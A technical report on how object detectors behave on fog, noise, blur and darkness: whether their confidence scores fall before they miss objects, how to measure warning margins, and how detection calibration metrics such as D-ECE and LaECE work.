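# Uncertainty and Abstention in Object Detectors When Images Are Degraded

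## What an object detector outputs and how images become degraded

An object detector is a computer vision model that finds and labels the objects in an image. For each object, it outputs a rectangle (the box), a class label such as "car" or "person", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Driver-assistance systems, search drones and security cameras use detectors. Nearly all modern detectors are neural networks trained on photographs on which people had drawn the correct boxes.

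Most of those photographs are clear. Cameras in use also produce images degraded by fog, rain, darkness, motion blur, sensor noise and heavy compression, and detectors do worse on them. The scores may fall while the boxes stay in place, which leaves time to slow down or call a person. Or a pedestrian may, without warning, disappear from the output or be labelled a traffic sign with a score of 0.9. Should a detector become uncertain before it fails, and does it? If it does, can a tracker, a motion planner or a human operator use that uncertainty? Much depends on the warning margin, which is the gap, measured in seconds or fog density, between the first warning and the first miss or confident mislabelling.

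### From a street image to a list of boxes

Take a photograph of a street with five pedestrians. Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026), in *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, write the detector as a function from an image x to a set of triples:

f(x) = {(bᵢ, cᵢ, sᵢ)}, for i = 1 to N(x)

Here bᵢ is a box, cᵢ is its class, sᵢ is its confidence score, and N(x) is the number of detections, which can be zero. An empty list is an ordinary output, and it looks the same whether the street is deserted or mud covers the lens.

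A detector starts with far more candidate boxes than there are objects in the image. Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, has a separate component that proposes candidate regions. The YOLO family attaches candidates to a fixed grid laid over the image, and transformer detectors such as RT-DETR use a fixed number of "queries", slots that can each produce a box. *VLOD-TTA* (Belal, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) reports roughly 8,400 candidates per image for YOLO-World and 900 for Grounding DINO, two detectors that accept class names as free text. The later stages filter or adjust these candidates. If no candidate covers a pedestrian partly hidden by fog, improving those stages cannot recover the pedestrian, as Deshmukh and colleagues point out.

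Next the network scores each candidate against each class. Designs differ in how they represent the absence of an object. Faster R-CNN has an extra class for background, and its scores over all classes add up to 1. For example, a candidate on bare tarmac might get 0.97 for background, while one on a blurred pedestrian might get 0.60 for background and 0.35 for person. Some older YOLO versions compute a separate objectness score, an estimate of whether the box holds any object, and multiply it by the class score. Most newer versions drop this and give each class an independent score, so background is the case where all the scores are low. In all these designs, a low score can mean either that there is probably no object or that there is one but it is hard to make out, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

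Dozens of candidate boxes usually cover the same pedestrian. Non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the others of that class that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the highest-scoring box that remains. YOLOv10 and RT-DETR don't need this step because their training favours a single box per object.

Finally, a deployed system discards any box that scores below its operating threshold. Belal and colleagues show an image with 167 overlapping candidate boxes on a real person. The highest score among them was 0.14, which was below the threshold, so the output left the person out. A smaller cluster elsewhere in the image reached 0.15 for a dog that was not there, so any threshold low enough to keep the person would also have kept the dog.

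Thresholds also vary widely between detectors. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three detectors that search drone images for missing people, setting each threshold at the value that best balanced missed detections against false alarms on clear images. On the drone dataset SARD, the thresholds were 0.96 for Faster R-CNN, 0.60 for RT-DETR and 0.30 for YOLOv11. A score of 0.5 would therefore be well above the threshold for YOLOv11 but well below the one for Faster R-CNN. Reading such a score as a probability requires first checking it against results, which is the purpose of calibration.

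### Hits, misses and average precision

To grade a detector, an evaluator compares its boxes with the hand-drawn ones and measures their agreement by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a pedestrian fills a box 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but sits 10 pixels too far right. The boxes overlap by 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. If the detector's box sat 20 pixels too far right, the IoU would drop to 2,000/6,000, or 0.33.

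*Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* (Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual definitions. A detection is correct if its class is right and its IoU with the real object reaches a cut-off, often 0.5. Otherwise it is a false alarm. A real object with no matching box is a miss. The box that sat 20 pixels off therefore produces both a false alarm and a missed pedestrian. Evaluators usually match boxes in order of score and allow one box per object, so a duplicate also counts as a false alarm.

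Two ratios follow from these counts:

- precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)
- recall = hits / (hits + misses)

The table is a worked example for the street image, using invented scores. The last two columns give precision and recall when the threshold is just low enough to keep that row's box.

| What the box covers | Score, clear image | Score, same image in fog | Result if kept | Precision | Recall |
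|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian A | 0.92 | 0.70 | hit | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Pedestrian B | 0.81 | 0.46 | hit | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Post box | 0.64 | 0.40 | false alarm | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Pedestrian C | 0.55 | 0.31 | hit | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Pedestrian D | 0.22 | 0.08 | hit | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Pedestrian E | no box | no box | miss | – | – |

With a threshold of 0.5 on the clear image, the system keeps four boxes, of which three are hits and one is a false alarm, so precision is 0.75. Pedestrians D and E are misses, so recall is 0.60. Raising the threshold can remove false alarms, but Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues note that it can only lower recall, since discarding boxes never adds a detection.

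Average precision (AP) summarises results across all thresholds in one number. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall, here 0.2 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.71. Standard toolkits smooth the curve slightly first, which would give about 0.72. Averaging AP over classes gives mean average precision (mAP), which many authors also call AP. Reported values are often multiplied by 100. The Pascal VOC dataset uses an IoU cut-off of 0.5, while COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, averages over cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.95, so a high score requires tighter boxes.

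In the fog column, every score is lower, and with the threshold still at 0.5 only pedestrian A is detected. Recall falls from 0.60 to 0.20, but average precision stays at 0.71 because it depends only on the order of the scores, which has not changed. A system that treated scores from 0.3 to 0.5 as uncertain, indicating a possible object, would still flag B and C, along with the post box. We cannot tell from average precision alone whether a detector in the field missed pedestrians, or whether its scores could have served as a warning. Vinaykumar and Kamasani report average precision alongside recall at a threshold set on clear images and then kept fixed, as it would be on a drone in flight.

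### Corruption benchmarks

Measuring the effect of fog properly requires images of the same scene with and without it, which are hard to capture. Researchers therefore degrade clear photographs in software. The objects stay in the same place, so the hand-drawn boxes remain valid and every new miss is caused by the degradation.

The standard recipe comes from image classification, where a model gives one label to a whole picture. In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of a well-known classification dataset. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, carried it over to detection the same year. They kept its 15 corruptions, in four groups:

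- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 degradations has five severity levels, which makes 75 conditions. The rules forbid training on any of the degradations, since the aim is to measure how well a detector performs on ones absent from its training. Averaged over all 75 conditions, a Faster R-CNN of that time fell from 36.3 to 18.2 AP on COCO. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with many small objects, the same type of detector kept only a third of its performance on clean images.

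Newer detectors start higher but still fall. Belal and colleagues ran the small version of YOLO-World on the corrupted COCO images, without adapting it in any way, and obtained these AP values:

| Corruption | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | 29.2 | 24.2 | 18.7 | 13.4 | 9.9 |
| Fog | 34.8 | 33.9 | 32.9 | 32.7 | 31.4 |
| Contrast loss | 34.9 | 33.2 | 29.7 | 19.0 | 5.4 |
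| Motion blur | 30.2 | 23.1 | 14.6 | 8.1 | 5.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 29.0 | 22.9 | 13.7 | 5.1 | 1.0 |

Average accuracy falls smoothly as severity increases, but the curves for individual corruptions differ widely. This synthetic fog hardly reduces accuracy. Contrast loss does little harm up to severity 3, then removes most of the accuracy within two steps, which leaves little room for a warning. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, plotted accuracy for YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO11 and RT-DETR on a mixture of corruptions and found a steady decline in all four. They kept every box that scored above 0.001, far below any threshold a deployed system would use, so their curves measure how well the detectors rank boxes and give little information about the detections a driver or pilot would get.

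Degradation can make a detector report false objects as well as miss real ones. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani added strong water glare to their drone images, Faster R-CNN's false alarms rose from 33 to 655 and its precision fell from 0.967 to 0.513.

The severity levels 1 to 5 are settings in a program, and a 3 for one corruption has no fixed relation to a 3 for another. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), from the same Fraunhofer group, measured how far each setting moves an image from its original. Gaussian blur at severity 1 softens the image in one widely used toolkit and leaves it practically unchanged in another. Elastic distortion changes the image less at severity 3 than at severity 2. It also shifts the objects without shifting their labelled boxes, so part of the measured drop in accuracy is due to labelling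 error.

Measuring how much the pixels change does not make severity levels comparable across corruptions either. On that paper's signal-to-noise measure, where lower means a stronger change, fog at severity 1 scores 13.9 decibels and Gaussian noise at severity 3 scores 15.8. The fog alters the pixels more, yet YOLO-World reaches 34.8 AP in fog and only 13.7 in noise. Severity is useful for ordering most versions of a single corruption, but a warning margin of "one severity step" means little unless the corruption and toolkit are also stated.

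### Unfamiliar objects, poor images and poorly trained models

A street detector can fail on both a foggy photograph of a car and a sharp photograph of a camel, but for different reasons. The detector was trained to detect cars, and the fog changes only the car's appearance. Deshmukh and colleagues classify this as covariate shift, a change in the inputs while the relation between input and label stays the same. The camel belongs to a class that was missing from training, so no score for "car" or "person" can be correct. A test for unfamiliar content may not flag the foggy street, and a test of image quality may not flag the camel. This report is concerned with degraded images of known objects.

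Even for those, a low score can have more than one cause. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, following a 2017 paper by Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal, distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise and variability in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which reflects the limits of the model. If fog has completely hidden a pedestrian, more training won't help, and the remedy is another sensor or a slower speed. If the pedestrian is still discernible but the detector never trained on fog, more training data should help. An operator would like to know which case applies, but the output deserves less trust for now either way.

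Experiments can partly separate the loss of information in an image from a detector's failure to use what remains. In Vinaykumar and Kamasani's mildest darkness, with a third of the light left, Faster R-CNN still found 45% of the people in one set of drone images. RT-DETR found none of them, so it failed to use information that was still in the images. At the strongest setting, with under a twentieth of the light, none of the three detectors found anyone on either dataset. They then retrained the SARD detectors on images with only the milder levels of darkness. Recall at the strongest level rose from zero to 0.12 for Faster R-CNN, 0.06 for RT-DETR and 0.19 for YOLOv11, so at least that much of the failure was due to the models.

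Studies of fog give stronger evidence that training on degraded images helps detectors. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) compares two versions of YOLOv5m, a detector trained here to spot drones. One learned from clear images, the other from an even mixture of clear and foggy ones. The mixed-trained version did better at all ten fog levels, and at the fifth it reached an mAP of 0.408, which was 0.320 higher than the clear-trained version. Most of what the clear-trained version missed at that level was still present in the images. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) reports a similar result for three sizes of YOLO11. Models trained only on clear images had the lowest average accuracy in fog, and their accuracy varied most between fog levels. Cleaning up the foggy images before detection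 also helped those models, though it did not restore their clear-weather accuracy.

These degradations are all synthetic, and success on them may not carry over to real ones. Vinaykumar and Kamasani also tested YOLOv11 on 300 real night photographs, and it found 2 of 759 people. It found 4 after the retraining that had worked on artificial darkness. The photographs show lit city streets, while the detector had trained on staged rescue scenes, so darkness, unfamiliar surroundings and gaps in training probably all contributed. Nobody has yet run the matching daytime test that would begin to separate these causes.

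## Whether a detector becomes uncertain before it fails

Vinaykumar and Kamasani ran a YOLOv11 detector on real night photographs, and it found 2 of 759 people. The count doesn't show whether the detector drew low-scoring boxes around the other 757, which a system could have used as a warning, or no boxes at all. Anyone relying on a detector in worsening weather would want to know which, and finding out requires a testable definition of becoming uncertain before failing.

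### The property and the warning margin

Here, a detector counts as becoming uncertain before it fails if, as severity rises, an object's score enters the uncertain range or the system issues an image-level warning before the detector misses the object or confidently mislabels it. The uncertain range is a middle band of scores, such as 0.3 to 0.7, that the system treats as a possible object. An image-level warning marks the whole image as unreliable, whether or not the detector has produced a box. A confident mislabelling is a wrong class with a score above the uncertain range.

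To test this, take an object that the detector finds with a high score in the clear image, and degrade the image in small steps. Call the severity at the first warning w and the severity at the first miss or confident mislabelling f. The warning margin is then

M = f − w

If M is positive, the detector became uncertain before it lost the object. If M is zero or negative, or no warning ever came, the failure was silent. In a video, the same subtraction gives a time in seconds, which is more useful to a driver or pilot. An object that the detector never loses has no margin, so an evaluator should count such objects separately. The spread of margins matters more than their average, because the mean could be two severity levels even if the detector loses one pedestrian in ten without warning.

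### How fast the score falls

Suppose an object's score follows the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(4 − k·s))

Here s is the severity and k sets how strongly each unit of severity lowers the score. The score is 0.98 in the clear image, where s = 0. It drops to 0.7 when 4 − k·s = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, and to 0.3 when 4 − k·s ≈ −0.85. The uncertain range therefore runs from s = 3.15/k to s = 4.85/k, which is 3.15 to 4.85 for k = 1 but only 0.79 to 1.21 for k = 4.

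| Severity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, k = 1 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Score, k = 2.7 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Score, k = 4 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All three curves pass through every score in the range, so all three formally satisfy the property, but the time they spend in the uncertain range differs greatly. If a car drives into a fog bank that thickens by one unit of severity every two seconds, the score stays in that range for 3.4 seconds with k = 1 and for 0.85 seconds with k = 4. At 20 metres per second, the car covers 68 metres in the first case and 17 in the second.

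The middle row shows why a benchmark that tests only whole severity levels can't establish that a detector failed without first becoming uncertain. With k = 2.7, the score is 0.79 at level 1 and 0.20 at level 2, so the benchmark would record an abrupt loss even though the score passed through the uncertain range between those levels.

The amount of warning also depends on the operating threshold. A system that discards boxes scoring below 0.3 can use the whole uncertain range as a warning, while one that discards them below 0.5 loses half of it. With k = 1, a system using the 0.96 threshold that Vinaykumar and Kamasani set for Faster R-CNN on SARD would drop the object at severity 0.82, long before its score fell to 0.7. A system with a high threshold therefore needs a second, lower one for warnings.

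Curves of average accuracy don't show the margin either. If a detector loses a hundred objects abruptly, each at a different severity, its average accuracy declines smoothly even though no object's confidence score fell beforehand. The steady decline that Becker and colleagues plotted for four detectors could therefore come from abrupt losses or from gradually falling scores.

### Fading scores

In the mildest kind of failure, the box stays on the object while its score falls. Fog reduces the contrast between a pedestrian and the road, which leaves the network less evidence for "person". In a detector with a background class, the lost probability mostly goes to background. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (Huseljic, Herde and colleagues, 2024) includes an image of a giraffe behind a fence, for which DETR, a transformer detector, rated background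 only slightly more probable than giraffe. That near-tie could serve as a warning, but a system that reports only the most probable class discards it, because it outputs no box when that class is background.

A set of pictures in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* shows a single drone at all ten of the study's fog levels. The detector trained on clear images finds the drone at the first two levels, with a falling score, and loses it from the third level on. Results for the whole test set follow a similar course:

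| Fog level | Contrast left at image centre | Recall, clear-trained | Precision, clear-trained | Recall, fog-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 0.919 | 0.971 | 0.896 |
| 1 | 11% | 0.745 | 0.866 | 0.862 |
| 2 | 7% | 0.580 | 0.800 | 0.844 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.382 | 0.727 | 0.816 |
| 4 | 3% | 0.362 | 0.339 | 0.790 |
| 5 | 2% | 0.187 | 0.320 | 0.760 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.010 | 0.085 | 0.251 |

For the drones that the clear-trained detector still found, confidence scores fell, at least in aggregate, and no confident detections remained by about the fifth level. Box accuracy changed little, with a mean IoU near 0.75 throughout.

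The study does not show whether the scores faded early enough to warn of missed drones, because even its thinnest fog lowered recall by 17 points. The contrast column is calculated from the study's fog formula, which multiplies the light from the scene by e^(−βd). The fog density β runs from 0.05 to 0.14, and the simulated distance d is about 44 at the centre of a full-size frame. Contrast there therefore drops to about a ninth of its full value between the clear images and the thinnest fog. If most scores enter the uncertain range before the first drones disappear, they do so in fog thinner than any the study tested. The study also scored its video frames one at a time, so it does not measure how many seconds of warning the scores would give.

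### Boxes that vanish

A box can also disappear without first getting a low score. The detector may produce no candidate box for a faint pedestrian, which leaves nothing to score, or the score may fall too steeply, as with a large k.

Duplicate removal can delete a box that scored well. Two pedestrians walking side by side overlap in the image, and blur may lead the detector to draw both boxes slightly too wide. If the boxes' overlap exceeds the set limit, the procedure deletes the lower-scoring box as a duplicate, even if its score was 0.8.

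Both fading and vanishing occurred in Vinaykumar and Kamasani's low-light tests. The table shows the results at their mildest setting, which cut the light to a third, on two sets of drone images. The HERIDAL images were taken from high above wilderness, and the SARD images from lower down.

| Dataset and detector | Recall, clear | Recall, a third of the light | AP, clear | AP, a third of the light |
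|---|---|---|---|---|
| HERIDAL, Faster R-CNN | 0.745 | 0.451 | 0.785 | 0.537 |
| HERIDAL, RT-DETR | 0.792 | 0.000 | 0.835 | 0.001 |
| HERIDAL, YOLOv11 | 0.769 | 0.047 | 0.803 | 0.064 |
| SARD, Faster R-CNN | 0.879 | 0.419 | 0.896 | 0.546 |
| SARD, RT-DETR | 0.888 | 0.260 | 0.929 | 0.421 |
| SARD, YOLOv11 | 0.891 | 0.184 | 0.928 | 0.247 |

The recall columns use each detector's fixed threshold, while AP counts boxes at every score. Since precision is at most 1, AP can hardly exceed the recall a detector would reach with no threshold, so it gives a rough minimum for the share of people who had any matching box. RT-DETR on SARD kept boxes for 26% of the people, but its AP implies that at least 42% had one, so about 16% had only boxes that scored too low to keep. A lower warning threshold would have caught at least some of these people.

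On HERIDAL, RT-DETR's AP fell from 0.835 to 0.001. Vinaykumar and Kamasani conclude that the correct boxes are absent, not just below the threshold. The AP doesn't quite establish this, because it would also be near zero if correct boxes existed but ranked below many false ones. The difference hardly matters for a warning, since lowering the threshold would not have separated the people from the false detections in either case.

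Vinaykumar and Kamasani also checked whether boxes drift off a person before they disappear, which could have served as a warning. They compared each surviving box with the one the same detector drew on the clear image. For YOLOv11 on SARD, average agreement never fell below 0.78, even under corruptions that removed nearly every detection. Agreement was lower under motion blur on HERIDAL, where the 34 YOLOv11 boxes that survived the mildest setting averaged only 0.62. But at that setting the three detectors' recalls were already between 0.003 and 0.107, so the drift appeared along with the failure.

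### Labels that flip

A detector can also fail by keeping the box but changing its label, for example from "person" to "traffic sign" with a score of 0.9. Whether this can happen without a period of uncertainty depends on how the detector scores classes. In some detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, the scores over all classes add up to 1. If a single candidate's scores change gradually, the two leading classes must have equal scores when the label switches, so the top score must fall to 0.5 or lower. Newer YOLO versions with independent class scores can give both "person" and "traffic sign" a score of 0.9, so a slight change in the image can switch the label while the top score stays high.

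Even in Faster R-CNN, this protection applies only to a single candidate box as the fog thickens in small steps. The final output may switch between candidates. Suppose one candidate on the pedestrian scores 0.81 for person and a neighbouring one scores 0.80 for traffic sign. If duplicate removal works within each class, both boxes remain, and their contradictory labels are a warning. If it ignores class, as in Vinaykumar and Kamasani's pipeline, only the higher-scoring box remains, so a little more fog can switch the output from a confident "person" to a confident "traffic sign".

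Deliberately crafted perturbations can make a detector fail without first making it uncertain. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) reviews attacks that make detectors miss objects or mislabel them.

It is harder to say how often ordinary fog or blur flips a label. The drone-search and anti-drone studies each have only one class, so no label could flip in them. In studies with many classes, the usual counts mix flips with other errors. *Are All Marine Species Created Equal?* (2025), a study of underwater detection, explains that a well-placed box with the wrong class counts as both a false alarm and a miss. The totals are the same when a detector misses a pedestrian and raises an unrelated false alarm elsewhere in the image. Distinguishing flips from such cases requires a breakdown by error type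 at each severity of degradation.

### Which failure dominates

Misses are common even before any degradation. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) ran YOLOv8 on ordinary COCO photographs with a threshold of 0.5, and it found 64.3% of the people. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) breaks down the errors of a modified YOLOv10 on ordinary drone images. Misses lowered average precision by 10.2 points, more than any other type of error, and false alarms on background lowered it by 6.4.

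A change of surroundings can shift a detector's errors much further towards misses. In a benchmark for self-aware detection, where a detector may reject a whole image, Faster R-CNN was trained on one set of driving images and tested on another with more varied weather and lighting. With thresholds chosen on the first set, it missed 58.1% of the objects in the second, but only 13.2% of the boxes it kept were wrong. With synthetic corruptions added, it missed 74.7% of the objects, and the share of wrong boxes fell to 12.2%. Results for a second type of detector, ATSS, were much the same.

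On uncorrupted everyday photographs in the same benchmark, Faster R-CNN's errors were more evenly balanced. It missed 52.3% of the objects, and 48.5% of the boxes it kept were wrong. With corruptions, these figures rose to 72.4% and 52.2%. On both driving images and everyday photographs, corruption raised the share of missed objects far more than the share of wrong boxes. Some of the misses were not silent, because the detector rejected about 6% of the uncorrupted driving images outright, and the objects in rejected images count as missed.

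Photographs of real weather provide weaker evidence of the same pattern. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) shows example driving scenes. In fog, the detector still finds large vehicles but fewer objects overall. In rain, it becomes more selective. In a scene with changing light, it finds a nearby vehicle but misses pedestrians and buses. These are a few chosen pictures, so they don't show how common the failure is.

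There are exceptions, in which the detector produces many false boxes and so at least gives an operator something to be suspicious of. Water glare multiplied Faster R-CNN's false alarms on SARD about twentyfold, as the previous section described. In the anti-drone study, precision fell from 0.727 at the third fog level to 0.339 at the fourth, where about two-thirds of the boxes were wrong, while recall hardly changed.

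### When accuracy falls and uncertainty does not rise

Huseljic and colleagues tested more directly whether a detector's uncertainty rises when its accuracy falls. They adjusted the last layers of COCO-trained Faster R-CNN and DETR models for ten traffic classes, then ran both detectors on photographs of the same classes from another collection, Open Images. The test changed the source of the images rather than adding fog or noise, but accuracy still dropped. DETR's mAP fell from 0.488 to 0.381 and Faster R-CNN's from 0.473 to 0.387. Calibration error, the mismatch between scores and results (explained in the next section), rose from 0.059 to 0.099 for DETR and from 0.085 to 0.150 for Faster R-CNN.

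To measure uncertainty, they used entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over all classes, including background. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and largest when the classes share it equally. A candidate with 0.98 for person and 0.02 for background has an entropy of 0.10, while an even split between the two gives 0.69. Entropies should have been higher on the harder photographs if the detectors had become less certain. Huseljic and colleagues saw no noticeable difference in entropy between the two sets of photographs, although both detectors had lost about a fifth of their accuracy on the harder set.

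This is the strongest evidence here against assuming that a detector becomes uncertain before it fails, but it has limits. The test compares two whole collections, so it doesn't follow any one object through worsening conditions. The method also records each missed object as a background prediction with a probability of 1. Every miss therefore has zero entropy, so predictions on the harder photographs may look more certain than the underlying candidates were.

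The same study shows that the steps after the network can reverse the direction of the error. Among Faster R-CNN's raw candidates, object probabilities were too low and background probabilities too high. In the final output, after the threshold and duplicate removal, the reverse was true.

An invented example suggests why duplicate removal would do this. Suppose 100 candidate boxes each score about 0.6 for person. Seventy lie on ten real people, seven to a person, and the other thirty each lie on a different bush. Seventy per cent of the boxes are correct, so a score of 0.6 is slightly too low. Duplicate removal keeps one box for each person and one for each bush. Only ten of the remaining forty boxes are correct, or 25 per cent, so a score of 0.6 is now much too high.

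Both errors matter for warnings. If the scores of the final boxes are too high, the warning comes late, because a box can stay above 0.7 after its real chance of being correct has fallen well below that. Among the raw candidates, the network is too confident in background, so candidates it scores as almost certainly background cover real objects more often than their scores imply. A warning system that uses only the final boxes misses these candidates. DETR does not use duplicate removal, and its calibration error was lower than that of Faster R-CNN's final boxes on every dataset in the study. Its object scores were still too high, though, so omitting duplicate removal does not eliminate overconfidence.

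### Arguments for and against requiring a warning

The main reason to want a detector to become uncertain before it fails is that a miss leaves nothing to examine at run time, whereas a person can look at a false alarm and dismiss it. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) presents a method that estimates how likely each of a detector's output boxes is to be wrong. The method has to leave out misses, because a missed object has no box to assess. Once a pedestrian has disappeared from the output, any sign of that pedestrian must come from earlier frames or another sensor.

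Zimmermann and colleagues call such cases silent failures. They argue for monitors that raise an alert early enough for the system to fall back on something safer, such as a cautious manoeuvre or a call to a human operator. The alert does not have to come from the detector's scores. Vinaykumar and Kamasani, whose three detectors all failed in the strongest simulated low light, suggest measuring ambient light on the aircraft, which is cheap and works even when the detector outputs no detections.

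False warnings also occur, and Zimmermann and colleagues name alarm fatigue as a key difficulty. A monitor that reacts to any unfamiliar image would add to it, since unfamiliar images don't always reduce accuracy. When Huseljic and colleagues tested detectors of giraffes and elephants on photographs from the second collection, accuracy rose slightly because the animals were larger and there were fewer of them in each picture. Visible damage is also an imperfect guide to how much accuracy a detector loses. Becker and colleagues found that distortions designed to imitate ordinary loss of image quality generally reduced accuracy less than corruptions designed to disrupt the structure of the scene. A later section covers the consequences of false warnings.

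Another objection is that a detector could satisfy the definition by always being uncertain. If it scored every box 0.5 in all weather, a warning would precede every miss, but the warnings would be useless. An uncertain range that doesn't suit the detector can have nearly the same effect. On ordinary COCO photographs, which contain about 7 objects each, the ATSS detector in the self-aware benchmark produced 5.2 boxes per image scoring above 0.3, but only 0.3 scoring above 0.7. With an uncertain range from 0.3 to 0.7, nearly all its detections in good conditions would count as uncertain. Faster R-CNN, by comparison, produced 5.2 boxes per image scoring above 0.7. The range therefore has to be chosen for each detector, and a warning margin means little without the rate of warnings on clear images.

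The most serious objection is that effort put into warnings might do more good if put into making detectors robust. At the third fog level in the anti-drone study, the clear-trained detector found 38% of the drones and the fog-trained one found 82%. A perfect warning system on the first detector would not have found any of the drones it missed. Fog training also reduced average precision in clear air by 9%. The effect of training on degraded images can also vary by detector. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani retrained theirs on darkened images, Faster R-CNN improved on average under the other corruptions, while RT-DETR's recall fell by more than 0.03 in 17 of 24 other conditions.

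However, greater robustness doesn't bring better warnings of failure. The fog-trained detector's recall fell from 0.896 in clear air to 0.251 in the heaviest fog, yet the most common score among the drones it still found stayed near 0.8 at every fog level. Someone relying on those scores would have had little reason to suspect that the detector was missing three drones in four. This may be partly because the simulated fog is thinner towards the edges of the image, so the detected drones include some that the fog barely obscured. But real fog is uneven too, and a few clear detections in one part of the view are little evidence of how well the detector is working in the rest.

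Training also stops helping once the object is lost from the image. In the heaviest simulated fog, a drone at the centre of the frame differs from the sky by only about 0.2 grey levels, compared with 100 before the fog was added, and rounding to whole levels erases most of the remaining difference. In those conditions, a camera-based system can at best report that visibility is too poor for detection.

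## Measuring and correcting the confidence scores

An uncertain range from 0.3 to 0.7 gives useful warnings only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often its boxes are correct. If half the boxes with a score of 0.8 are wrong, those boxes trigger no warning, because they score above the range. Engineers can measure any mismatch on images with hand-drawn boxes and correct much of it without retraining the detector.

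### What a score of 0.8 should mean

The usual definition comes from Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*. Of 100 boxes with a score of 0.9, 90 should be correct. To measure how far a detector departs from this, an evaluator sorts its boxes into bins by score and compares the mean score in each bin with the precision there. The detection expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of boxes in each bin:

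D-ECE = Σⱼ (nⱼ / n) × |mean scoreⱼ − precisionⱼ|

Suppose a detector outputs 60 boxes with a mean score of 0.9, of which 48 are correct, and 40 boxes with a mean score of 0.6, of which 26 are correct. The gaps between the mean score and the fraction correct are 0.10 and 0.05, so D-ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Most papers multiply this by 100, so they would report 8. On that scale, Küppers and colleagues measured 19.2 for a ready-made Faster R-CNN on COCO.

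D-ECE treats a box that barely reaches the IoU cut-off the same as one that fits perfectly. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, who built the self-aware benchmark described earlier, wanted the score to reflect the fit as well. Their localisation-aware error compares the mean score with precision multiplied by the mean IoU of the correct boxes. They calculate it for each class c and then average over the K classes, so that common classes don't dominate:

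LaECE = (1/K) Σ_c Σⱼ (n_cj / n_c) × |mean score_cj − precision_cj × mean IoU_cj|

LaECE still counts a box just below the cut-off as worthless. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, removed the cut-off. Their version, LaECE0, compares the mean score with the mean IoU of all the boxes in a bin, counting a box that touches no matching object as 0:

LaECE0 = (1/K) Σ_c Σⱼ (n_cj / n_c) × |mean score_cj − mean IoU_cj|

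They illustrate the difference with two boxes on cars, one with an IoU of 0.74 and the other 0.48. The last two columns give each box's ideal score under each measure, with a cut-off of 0.5.

| Measure | 100 boxes with a score of 0.8 are calibrated if | IoU 0.74 | IoU 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-ECE | 80 of them are correct | 1 | 0 |
| LaECE | the share correct times their mean IoU is 0.8, for example 94 correct with a mean IoU of 0.85 | 0.74 | 0 |
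| LaECE0 | the mean IoU of all 100 is 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Under LaECE0, a loose box on a real car gets a middling score instead of zero, which is useful for warnings. But it also makes middling scores ambiguous. A score of 0.4 could mean a definite pedestrian with a badly placed box, or an even chance of a pedestrian with a well-placed one. The difference matters when a planner is deciding whether to brake.

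### Calibration and missing objects

Imagine 100 pedestrians, photographed first in clear weather and then in fog. Every box that the detector draws has a score of 0.9.

| | Clear | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes with a score of 0.9 | 100 | 20 |
| Correct boxes | 90 | 18 |
| Missed pedestrians | 10 | 82 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| D-ECE | 0 | 0 |

The detector is perfectly calibrated in both conditions, but in fog it misses 82 pedestrians out of 100. LaECE and LaECE0 also leave out the pedestrians it misses, because they average over the boxes the detector produced. Küppers and colleagues acknowledged this limit when they chose precision as the standard. Someone who sees only a detector's output can't calibrate its scores to recall, because a missed object has no score.

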